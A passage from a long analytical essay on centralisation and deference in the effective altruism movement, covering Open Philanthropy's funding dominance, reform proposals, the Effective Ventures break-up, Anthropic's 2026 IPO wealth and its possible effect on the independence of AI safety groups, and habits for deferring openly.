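The philosopher Michael Plant thought MacAskill's own description showed that effective altruism was highly centralised. By MacAskill's estimate, Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 per cent of the money for building the movement, and Effective Ventures housed most of the work. MacAskill had also named 17 senior figures, all of whom had worked at one or the other. Plant rated the movement about eight out of ten for centralisation, compared with two or three for environmentalism or feminism. He wasn't persuaded otherwise by the lack of a formal leader, arguing that if a small group holds an invitation-only "leaders' forum", other people will reasonably conclude that it is in charge.

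A commenter replied that Plant was treating funding as the only kind of decision. Effective altruist organisations are mostly small and plan their own strategies. Open Philanthropy could threaten to withdraw its money whenever it disliked a plan, but the commenter said it didn't do this.

Both descriptions can be true. Lewars says organisations consider how the funder is likely to react to a plan. If so, the funder can influence a decision without threatening anyone or even knowing about it. Directors then decide separately but with the same funder in mind. Plant's critics objected that a reformed Centre for Effective Altruism might fail because Open Philanthropy wouldn't support it. This objection strengthened his case, and he replied that if so much depended on one funder's opinion, the movement was very centralised.

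### Whose money is it?

Nick Whitaker made the strongest objection to collective funding in *The EA community does not own its donors’ money* (2023), where he argued that Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune belongs to them. They may want advice from effective altruists, but that doesn't oblige them to let effective altruists decide how to spend it. The reformers also had no way to force them to. If charities jointly refused the couple's money until the couple gave way, hundreds of people might lose their jobs and other donors would stay away.

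Whitaker also argued that Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who then ran Open Philanthropy together, would choose better grants than members picked by lottery. He was more sympathetic to giving members a say over EA Funds, because it belonged to Effective Ventures rather than a private donor.

Moskovitz replied that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal but gave up on it because he couldn't see who would vote. He had consulted Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who now worked on government by lottery. Rosenstein thought that an electorate worked well only if it was the people who live in a place or everybody in the world. If anyone could join by paying a fee, outsiders could buy control of a great deal of money. Moskovitz mentioned that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had narrowly escaped such a takeover. He also expected voters to favour popular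 causes such as climate change over neglected ones.

Berger added that the usual moral case for democracy, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, wouldn't put effective altruists in control. The people with the best claim to decide how to distribute bed nets would be those who will sleep under them. Cremer and Kemp wanted research on extinction to reflect the values of humanity, but Cremer's list would have given the votes mainly to members of a small and unusual movement.

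The reformers and their sympathisers had several answers. One commenter on Whitaker's essay argued that people who had done valuable work for the movement had a moral claim to some of the fortunes that others had made to give away. That argument might apply to someone who took a low salary to help build a donor's company on the understanding that the profits would go to charity, but it is hard to see how it applies to most members.

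Another commenter expected democratic institutions to have even worse flaws than the existing ones, but still wanted to try them alongside, because they might fund important work that the others missed. This argument works even if members own nothing, as long as donors are curious enough to try it. It also fits Cremer's proposal to begin with small sums. Moskovitz's worry about a takeover carries much less weight when little money is at stake, and an experiment could have tested Whitaker's belief that the professionals choose better. Other readers suggested letting people bet against particular grants, or giving more people money to distribute. Either would bring in outside judgement without having to define who counts as a member.

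Plant's proposal avoided the ownership problem because it left donors in control of their money. He wanted the Centre for Effective Altruism to become a society whose members pay fees and elect its officers, as members of the American Philosophical Association do. The Centre runs the main conferences and the forum, and he thought the harder a service is to avoid, the stronger the case for giving its users control.

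Whitaker was right about who owns the money, but his argument for trusting the professionals was partly about two men, one of whom, Karnofsky, has since gone to work at Anthropic. Ownership also doesn't settle questions about whistleblowers, conflicts of interest or who should run the conferences.

### Why voting might not reduce deference

If members vote, a leader can no longer decide alone, but members may still vote as the leader advises. Whitaker observed that many effective altruists got most of their information from Karnofsky's blog and Open Philanthropy's research, and he gave this as a reason to leave the decisions with Open Philanthropy. It also suggests that a panel of members would often repeat Open Philanthropy's own views.

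A minority of followers can make a majority vote much less accurate. A majority of 101 independent judges, each right 60 per cent of the time, is right about 98 per cent of the time. If 21 of them instead adopt the opinion of one admired writer, who is also right 60 per cent of the time, the group's accuracy falls to about 71 per cent. The group is almost certain to be right when the writer is right, but when the writer is wrong, the 80 independent judges outvote the followers only about 28 per cent of the time.

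An election could even increase deference. One of Plant's critics pointed out that representative assemblies helped states centralise by making cities easier to tax. An elected Centre for Effective Altruism could likewise claim to speak for the movement, and members might trust its opinions more. Plant partly accepted this. He thought the Centre already had a leading role and wanted to make that role legitimate.

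The public discussion that Cremer wanted before each vote would probably do more to reduce deference than the vote itself. People would have to give their reasons, and others could find the weak ones. Open Philanthropy could hold such discussions without giving up control of any money. Moskovitz might welcome them, since he told Berger that he disliked being responsible for funding decisions "even when I'm largely deferring it to you".

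Effective altruists in Norway already had a democratic organisation, EA Norway. Its members pay a fee and elect the board at a yearly assembly, where they can also pass resolutions that the board must consider. Under a former director, from 2018 to 2021, the fees roughly covered the cost of the assembly, and most of the budget came from a Centre for Effective Altruism grant. The board found private donors to fund the director's salary, so that it could return the grant if it ever refused to follow the Centre's guidelines. It never had to return the grant, though the staff were open about their disagreements with the Centre and pushed for some changes. The private donations probably gave them more freedom to disagree than the elections did, because elections wouldn't have paid anyone's salary if the board had returned the grant.

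### What changed

The biggest change was the break-up of Effective Ventures. In December 2023, after settling with the FTX estate, it announced in *EV updates* that it would turn the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects into separate organisations. MacAskill had expected only about half of them to leave. 80,000 Hours announced its decision to leave that same month, and later completed the move by creating two British entities, each with its own board. The Centre confirmed its departure in January 2024 in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*.

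Separate boards can disagree with each other, and a lawsuit against one charity no longer threatens all the rest. Oversight also needed to improve. A commenter on *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* was frustrated that such a central organisation had lacked some basic controls, even though the regulator found no wrongdoing. A member of Giving What We Can's team later credited Effective Ventures with helping it set up sound governance from the start. But the new organisations could still get much of their money from the same large funder, and community members who trusted 80,000 Hours' career advice had no new reason to check it.

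The leadership changed less than the legal structure. In February 2024 Effective Ventures announced in *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* that Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel would leave its British board. Both had wanted to leave about a year earlier but stayed to help after FTX collapsed. Eli Rose moved from the American board to fill one of the vacancies. That month the Centre for Effective Altruism got a new chief executive, Zachary Robinson, who had run Effective Ventures' American charity since January 2023. All four were on MacAskill's list of 17 senior figures. Somebody involved in recruiting trustees explained that few people wanted to join the board of a charity that was winding down. Plant had applied to join the board, saying he hoped to explore democratic reforms, and was rejected at the first stage.

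Robinson described the reforms in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, and one reader thought both organisations had become much more open under him. A heading in the discussion, *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”*, is close to what Cremer said in 2020.

The movement also set up a reform project, led by Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism with Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald. According to its summary, which The Nonlinear Library published as audio, Wise catalogued nearly all the past year's forum posts and comments about reform, and Donald made a separate list for Open Philanthropy. They gathered about a dozen people to discuss the ideas and consulted current and former leaders. They also consulted experts on whistleblowing systems, though this fell far short of the legal and financial support that Cremer had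 asked for.

In November 2023, Wise and Gooen (2023) published *Further possible projects on EA reform*, a list of ideas they had considered, including a project to monitor risks that affect several organisations at once. They had completed some, but most were "still available if someone wants to make them happen". MacAskill had described this difficulty, in which everyone can see a gap but nobody has the job of filling it. The project also depended on people from the institutions it was supposed to examine. *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform* recommends funding such work with small and medium-sized donations, because leaders have an obvious conflict of interest when they decide whether to give up power.

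Funding changed the least. Open Philanthropy had been renamed but not split up when the proposed deadline for splitting the largest grantmakers passed in January 2026, and it was still by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to a popular forum post from December 2024, it was "nearly impossible" for larger organisations to diversify their funding soon. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has several evaluators judge grants, but it was already doing so before the reformers published their proposals.

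The main donors' preferences may have come to matter more in deciding what gets funded. Habryka argues, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, that Moskovitz's concern for his reputation has increasingly limited what Open Philanthropy can fund since mid-2023. Because the donors and staff communicated poorly, he says, a grant had to be obviously low-risk, not just low-risk. Open Philanthropy sent a written response but declined to join the recorded discussion. Habryka has an interest in the matter because he has sought grants for controversial projects. If he is right, the staff had less freedom to follow their own judgement after FTX than before, and applicants had more reason to avoid anything that might embarrass the donors.

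No large funder has let an assembly of members decide its grants, and members don't elect the movement's leaders. The Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Forum have also kept their names.

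## Does wealth from Anthropic make the community dependent again?

After FTX collapsed, MacAskill wanted the movement to find more large donors. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 has created many potential ones. But their new wealth is all in one company's shares, and some of the groups they are most likely to fund are meant to scrutinise that company.

### How much money is there?

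In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares at a $380 billion valuation. Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares* reports that investors couldn't buy as many as they had planned because staff wanted to keep their shares until the company went public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for a public offering with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion.

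*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) describes how this wealth could reach charities. Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees take part in a donation programme, in which the company matches the shares they pledge three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The table values all of this at $83 a share, using TechCrunch's estimates of employees' pledges.

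| Source | Value | How firm is it? | When could it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | Pledged through the company's programme | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | Terms filed with the regulator | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable | During 2027 |

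The total is nearly $250 billion, or about 60 times what Coefficient Giving had directed to all causes by mid-2025. The founders' pledges are the largest part and the least certain. Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. The match is more certain. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that it already appears as a non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors.

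Much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic decides how to spend the Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large gifts to traditional charities and direct payments to particular groups of people, and discusses workers who lose out to AI. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites an estimate that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that he saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty.

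By early December 2026, very little of the Anthropic money had moved. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, but many can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. The founders may have to wait up to a year. Anthropic had begun giving $50 million to charities around San Francisco, starting with a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and the firefighters' toy programme. It had also given $40 million during the year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

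People had been planning around the money for a year by then. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member of the community, argued that if billions were about to reach the charities he supported, his own donations would do more good if he made them first. He also thinks an Anthropic crash would do less damage than FTX's did, because Anthropic sells a real product and nobody could claw back donations that employees had made from honestly earned shares. Future donations could still shrink quickly. Between the first day of trading and the following Monday, the fund, the employees' pledges and the match together lost about $12 billion in value.

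### Who is connected to whom?

Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, which commits people to donate at least a tenth of their income. Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee who used to be married to MacAskill, was the 67th. Ben Mann, another co-founder, published a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as registered from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

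The best-known staff moves have been from the movement's largest funder to Anthropic. Karnofsky joined in January 2025, two years before most of the new money could arrive, and led the RSP rewrite that ended the company's commitment to pause. Carlsmith followed him from Open Philanthropy that November. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who funded a critic of the new RSP would therefore be funding criticism of work led by the organisation's own co-founder.

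Effective altruists also helped oversee Anthropic through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a growing share of the company's directors. In early 2025 the Trust had three members, all with ties to the movement. Zachary Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell.

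Only Shah is left on the trust. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Robinson and Bahl were leaving and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, was joining. It added the economist Ben Bernanke in July (Anthropic, 2026). By October, the other members were the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and one seat was vacant (Kahn, 2026). Robinson's departure ended an awkward overlap, because he had been responsible both for the movement's central organisation and for holding an AI company to its mission.

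The vacancy arose when Cuéllar left after about seven months to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said the Trust would choose his successor in the normal way. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, which is meant to keep them impartial, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

The Trust can choose most of the board, but it is also weaker than that suggests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. As *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out,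 the trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see what it would take to dissolve the Trust. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Effective altruists never had much formal control over Anthropic and now have less, while its employees are about to become some of the movement's largest donors.

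### Has Anthropic been candid about these ties?

When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said she was "not the expert" on it, didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

In a widely supported post on the EA Forum, one writer called it dishonest to suggest that Anthropic's ties to effective altruism weren't strong, and listed about a dozen, including early investments by Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. The writer complained that the Amodeis had been evasive about something anyone could look up, and so trusted them less to be honest when more was at stake. The writer didn't mind whether they called themselves effective altruists.

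An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company, though far less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee thought the quotations were misleading on their own, but sympathised with anyone whose interviewer is looking for a damaging remark, and added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists. Someone else found the 2017 wedding website of Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky, which described both as "excited about effective altruism". Other commenters thought it was unfair to quote a wedding website.

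The two women may have meant what they said, since people can leave a movement or dislike its name. But anyone who read only the interview would have badly underestimated the connection to the movement. Amodei was married to one of its most influential figures. Anthropic has obvious reasons to distance itself from the movement. eNCA reports that a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blames groups tied to the movement for a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants stricter regulation.

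One commenter on the forum post argued that if a movement expects its allies to get rich from one company's shares, outsiders can reasonably assume that its views on that company are biased until the movement shows otherwise. He compared this to asking effective altruists for an impartial opinion of cryptocurrency, and suggested a firewall between funders with a stake in Anthropic and the people who choose grants.

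### How could donors weaken critics without meaning to?

In spring 2026, another EA Forum user described how that bias might arise even if every donor meant well. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was important, and some took jobs at AI companies. The companies became enormously valuable, which made those employees rich. They now want to give their money away and will often do so through advisers and funds that the movement built, and some of the recipients evaluate the same companies.

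Employees' donations can influence groups without any threats, because employees will naturally prefer groups whose work makes sense to them, such as those that run tests for Anthropic's RSP or do alignment research the company can use. They are less likely to support PauseAI, which wants companies like theirs to stop. The author thinks years at Anthropic will also shape what employees understand by "AI safety". A commenter added that the company selects for certain beliefs when it hires, perhaps more strongly than it changes them afterwards.

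Suppose that groups whose work suits Anthropic receive $90 million a year and groups that want to stop it receive $10 million. New donors then add $200 million, with 3 per cent going to the groups that want to stop it. Those groups now have $16 million, 60 per cent more than before, but their share of the field's money has fallen from 10 per cent to about 5. Although nobody has cut their funding, they will still be outnumbered at conferences and in hearings, and a new researcher looking for work will mostly find jobs at the other groups.

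The author says that a group is captured once its funding has damaged its ability to publish findings that threaten its funders, even if it has no such findings now. A drug company that pays for the institute testing its drugs creates this problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest. The author argues that effective altruists are good at asking whether a charity is cost-effective but bad at noticing when donors' interests have affected what they count as effective. The problem is worse in AI safety, where feedback is scarce and many experts work for AI companies.

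This theory is mostly about dependence, but deference arises when employees are too busy to choose for themselves what to fund. Coefficient Giving now invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Transformer names Longview Philanthropy and two other organisations that offer similar help. If a hundred engineers all followed the same adviser, the number of donors would grow without adding any new judgements about what to fund.

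So far there is more reason to expect renewed dependence than evidence that it has happened. Karnofsky himself has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. But Coefficient Giving's staff might think that protests don't work, and most of the money they distribute comes from a Facebook fortune. Elmore's accusation would be stronger if Coefficient Giving had turned down protesters while funding equally speculative projects that Anthropic liked.

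### Can anyone test this?

The author of the essay made three predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up a dominant part of the funding for AI safety non-profits, which the author takes to mean more than 40 per cent.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's as a whole.
- METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it gets substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

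The author would admit to being wrong if the field got more than half of its money from outside the industry and its findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

Anthropic money could easily reach the 40 per cent mark. If everyone else's giving stayed at the $1.85 billion that Manifund forecast for 2026, about $1.2 billion a year from Anthropic would make up 40 per cent of the total. Employees' pledges and the match were worth about $66 billion at the offer price, and giving less than 2 per cent of that each year would provide the $1.2 billion. Deciding what to count as Anthropic money is harder, because Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in the company early, so some of what established funders give may also come from its shares.

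Reaching 40 per cent would show that the field had become dependent, but not that anyone had softened a report. The prediction about binding limits comes closer to testing whether anyone has, but donors who think a pause would be a mistake would produce the same result even if they owned no shares. Anthropic also supports some binding laws, such as California's SB 53, so a group can recommend legal limits without threatening the company. A more informative test would compare Anthropic employees' donations with those of people who hold similar views about AI but own no shares. If the shareholders gave much less to the company's critics, their financial interest would be the most likely reason.

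METR is an odd test case because it turns away some industry money. If it grew slowly for that reason, it would have stayed independent but smaller than it could have been.

The author called the predictions directional guesses rather than clean tests. The author didn't know what share of the field's money already came from Anthropic, and accepted that METR might thrive or struggle for unrelated reasons. The author thought the argument was weakest in moving from many individual preferences to "capture", since a community may just be funding what it believes in.

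### What could keep the field independent?

Anthropic's employees don't all think alike. The essay predicted that some would object to the new RSP and perhaps fund its critics, as people who work for drug companies sometimes do. Hubinger and Marks, both senior staff, have since said alarming things about Anthropic in public, and almost a tenth of the staff signed the July letter on slowing AI research. Signing the letter is limited evidence that someone would donate to Anthropic's critics, because a person can want the whole industry to slow down and still dislike a group that singles out Anthropic. Open criticism of the company has also continued. When Nathan Calvin attacked it in October, Amodei replied, according to Mowshowitz, that he was "a fan" of Calvin's investigative work and that something would be wrong if people didn't harshly criticise a company of Anthropic's size nearly every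 day.

Funding from other sources could make the community less dependent on Anthropic's wealth. Governments in Britain, the United States and the European Union are spending more on AI safety, and foundations with no roots in effective altruism, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund it. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to Bengio's LawZero, which is a large sum for a field of this size. Because the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, it might one day give as much as Anthropic's donors, but its money would mainly make safety groups dependent on a second AI company.

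Recipients can also refuse donations, and METR has declined some to protect its impartiality. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that in practice it is usually stricter. The written rule still allows gifts from ordinary engineers, which could add up to a large part of a small organisation's budget. At the time of Transformer's inquiries in March 2026, Epoch AI accepted money from large AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from those companies' employees.

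Anthropic's new RSP recommends outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company. A charity that depends on employees' donations might own no shares and so appear to qualify, but it would still lose income if its report made the share price fall. A stricter rule would limit how much of a reviewer's budget could come from people who hold Anthropic stock.

Conflict-of-interest rules matter most at Coefficient Giving, because it may advise many of the new donors. The essayist didn't know what rules it had and asked anyone who did to explain them. In its statement to Transformer, Coefficient Giving talked about moving more money "off the sidelines" and about the $300 million it had raised from other donors for global health. It has said that too much AI safety funding depends on it and that it wants other funders to correct its blind spots, which they can't do if they give it their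 money to distribute.

### The movement's critics and its answer

Anthropic's IPO brought these worries to a wider audience. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called the company "basically an EA organization" and expected the IPO to send billions to the movement. This overlooks how much of the money Anthropic itself will control. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued on the day trading began that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained that the movement increasingly gives its money to other effective altruists, despite saying it cares about distant strangers.

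The movement's leaders had answered earlier criticism that month in an AFP report that eNCA carried. Robinson said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" that people sometimes misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain them better. He saw the attention as a reason to be more open. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if that meant its story sometimes went untold. Neither addressed whether groups that take money from Anthropic's employees can judge the company fairly.

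Robinson points out that global health has long received much more money than AI, which is a fair reply to Jacobin. This is less reassuring about the AI safety groups, which are so few that a small part of the new money could pay for most of their work.

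## How can people rely on others without all making the same mistake?

New donors and separate boards can make it safer to disagree with a leader, but they don't help someone who has never formed an opinion of her own. Members of these communities have also suggested habits that people can adopt on their own. Some keep copied opinions from looking like independent ones. Others are meant to help people choose whom to trust, or to resist their own self-interest.

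### Saying that you are deferring

Benson-Tilsen thinks a person can become an expert on almost any small set of questions, but not on most of the questions she cares about. So in *The problem of graceful deference* he asks people to admit when they are deferring. Someone who expects general AI within a decade mainly because Alice does should say so, and then a critic can argue with Alice.

His follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), advises people to say where they got an idea, and to report both the estimate they reached on their own and the one they reached after hearing from others. Someone who can't defend a borrowed opinion can send the challenger to the person it came from. She can also say what would make her stop trusting that person, such as visible errors in his argument. Benson-Tilsen wants listeners to treat these as respectable answers, because otherwise people will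 pretend to have worked everything out themselves.

This can stop a cascade, as the earlier example of researchers deciding one after another whether to join an AI company shows. Chloe joined because Ana and Ben had, although her own hunch was unfavourable. If she says only that she followed them, Dev learns nothing, because in that model he already knew she would. But if she also reveals her hunch, and his own is unfavourable too, he puts the chance that joining is right at 43 per cent instead of 53, so he stays out and the cascade ends. Outside the model, people often can't tell who is copying, so even admitting to it helps, though sharing the independent impression helps more.

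In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano called his estimates of the risk of losing control of AI "all-things-considered". Readers therefore know that the estimates take other people's opinions into account, but they don't know what he would have estimated without them.

Admitting that you defer to a leader doesn't correct the leader's mistake. If ten people say they support a company because one funder does, a listener will count one opinion instead of ten, but all ten still support the company. A commenter on Joey Savoie's essay also feared that saying when they defer makes effective altruists more convincing without making them more accurate.

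Benson-Tilsen says he uses his own tools only "a bit", and the habit is also hard to teach. He has mentored many newcomers to AI safety, who ask established researchers at workshops what to work on. He never found a way to make them see that they were adopting a consensus.

### Supporting plans you can't judge

Benson-Tilsen also wishes people had been more open to approaches they didn't want to work on themselves or didn't know how to evaluate. Suppose one plan for preventing an AI catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of working, and an unrelated plan has a 10 per cent chance. If half the available people are enough for each plan, splitting them raises the chance that at least one plan works from 30 to 37 per cent. People who all trust the same strategist will all work on the first plan, though half of them add nothing to its chance of working.

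This calculation assumes that neither plan does harm. A failed research project may cost only some salaries, but a safety-minded AI company that fails may have sped up the race. Many people who supported OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't properly judge those strategies either. Benson-Tilsen's advice is therefore safest for plans whose worst likely result is wasted effort.

### Deferring less with experience

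Savoie thinks it is bad advice to tell everybody to defer more, or everybody to defer less. A driver who has never looked under the bonnet should trust the mechanic, but a hobbyist who has spent thousands of hours on cars may know more than the mechanic about a rare engine. He suggests roughly the following progression for effective altruists.

| Experience | Questions to leave to others | Questions to investigate |
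|---|---|---|
| Has read one book and spends an hour a week or less | Which specific charities are best? | Is GiveWell the best charity evaluator? |
| Has read three books and spent a year or two in a local group | Which unfamiliar causes are worth considering? | Which cause is best to focus on? |
| Has led a group for two years and worked at an organisation for one | What should a specific organisation's plan be? | How do I weigh competing values and kinds of evidence? |
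| Has worked full time in the movement for years | Which of two similar charities is better? | What are the movement's biggest weaknesses? |

The two donors in Savoie's essay fall at different points on this scale. John, the newcomer who gives to GiveWell's charities, doesn't plan to get deeply involved, so he is right to defer. Sally, who splits her donation between the EA Funds, works for an effective altruist organisation and has already spent several dozen hours investigating the unusual opportunities she knows of. Savoie points out that she could have been a grantmaker if she had happened to get a different job.

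The rule adds independent judges where they are most likely to be useful, and it requires little of beginners. Few people seem to follow it. In the survey of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, most of whom presumably have at least Sally's experience, only four of the 31 were trying to form much of their view about causes on their own.

Its weakness is that it measures experience mostly by time spent in the movement. Sally's years in the movement have made her better informed, but they have also made her mistakes more like the grantmakers'. An engineer who has worked on climate change for 20 years and just read her first book about effective altruism might catch errors that Sally would miss. In AI strategy, where feedback is scarce, long experience may also increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. This should worry anyone who shares Schubert's view that people already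 trust themselves too much.

### Choosing on behalf of many people

Ngo ends *What just happened?* with some standards for people who want others to trust them. One is to choose as if they were also deciding for many other people, because others may copy the decision or reach it by the same reasoning.

Suppose an engineer thinks that joining an AI company would bring dangerous AI forward by only a day, and that what she would learn there is worth it. If 300 people reason the same way, together they bring it forward by about ten months. Ngo's standard counters the argument, which Christiano and Tallinn both used, that somebody else would do the work or provide the money anyway. He thinks people who followed the standard would be less likely to join a harmful organisation to make it slightly less harmful.

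Carlsmith considered a similar argument and doubted that it obliges Anthropic to drop out of the race. Some competitors intend to keep racing whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic can't assume they will make the same choice it does. That is a reasonable defence for a company, but it is weaker for safety-minded recruits because they have often read the same arguments and know one another.

The standard could also produce the shared mistakes it is meant to prevent, if everybody adopts a policy that one admired thinker recommends and he is wrong. Someone choosing for many people should sometimes choose variety, for example by deciding that researchers like her should spread out over several approaches.

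### Writing down what would change your mind

Ngo also wants people to publish the beliefs that a decision depends on, and to say so when they change their minds or events prove those beliefs wrong. He prefers statements from individuals to statements from groups, because no particular person has to answer for what a group says. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance AI capabilities, Anthropic's staff and the wider community could have responded properly when the company began advancing them.

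Imagine that a researcher called Maya joins an AI company on the condition that it doesn't lead the race. If she writes that she will leave if the company becomes reckless, she can decide later what counts as reckless. She would do better to publish something like this before her first day:

- She is joining because she believes that the company won't release models clearly better than its rivals'.
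- She has only the chief executive's word for this.
- She will consider the belief false if the company's newest model stays at the top of two named independent rankings for three months.
- If that happens, she will either resign within a further three months or explain publicly why she is staying.

Two years later, the company takes the lead and keeps it. By then, Maya thinks that good safety research requires frontier models. This may be a good reason to stay. But readers can see that it isn't the reason she gave for joining, and that she adopted it after her shares became valuable. People who took jobs there because she did can decide whether the new reason convinces them.

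Naming the rankings in advance would avoid arguments like the one after Claude 3 over whether Anthropic had pushed the frontier. It also helps to tie the condition to events rather than to a document the company can rewrite. When the Anthropic employee who had written down his red lines was asked whether the 2026 version of the RSP crossed one of them, he answered that updating a policy is different from violating it, and that he thought the new version was better.

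Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith didn't want to rule out learning things there that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views. He saw no strong reason to mistrust his future conclusions. Maya's statement allows for this kind of change, since she can stay if she explains why.

Some beliefs are too hard to check for this to settle much. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems at tasks that people struggle to evaluate, told Ngo that he was following much the same policy as Christiano had. He agreed that he should stop if that policy had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that it had. He said that alignment research had made AI more profitable, but that today's models might have been considerably more dangerous without it. Ngo replied that nobody could reliably make that comparison, which left them with no agreed way to test a belief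 on which the team head's career depended.

### Giving up money or power

Ngo's remaining standard is that people who want to improve the world need enough integrity to sometimes move away from money, prestige or power. His example is MIRI, which kept its research private by default because publishing it might have helped people build more powerful AI. He considers donations and veganism poor evidence of integrity, since Bankman-Fried donated money and was vegan. He is more impressed by people who criticise the powerful when few others are doing so.

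Coxon meets this standard fairly well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from talking up the company's value. This removes one motive for bias but doesn't show that he is right about AI.

The standard also favours critics, because an employee who sincerely believes that Anthropic does good has no reason to give up her shares. She could donate them to charity, but Ngo warns against trusting people because they donate. Whether she criticises the company when she thinks it is wrong may be the fairest test for an employee who stays.

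Kulveit objected that people get no credit for restraint, and that the community tends to notice someone's integrity only after they have joined an AI company and left it. Ngo partly agreed. He acknowledged that his money and prestige came from working at OpenAI, and said this should make people more sceptical of him and his advice. He thought he deserved more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do research at Cambridge, when he had less money and prestige. He also named Ben Hoffman as someone who had seen the problems early without the wider community taking much notice.

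One reader suggested that researchers could prove they had held back a dangerous idea by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, then revealing the text once somebody else had made the idea public. Another had considered doing this but found that showing the idea was any good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Ngo didn't mind if a community that rewards restraint stayed small, because he thought it would achieve more in the long run. Kulveit doubted that most people could keep making such sacrifices and preferred to change what the community rewards.

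### Time and coordination

Independent judgement takes a lot of time. Carlsmith had nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy to investigate questions such as how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. He often meets people who wish they had similar time to form their own views.

People who think for themselves may also find it harder to act together. One commenter on Savoie's essay disliked the movement's deference but thought that deferential groups were better at cooperating and getting things done. The commenter added that such movements have done both terrible and wonderful things.

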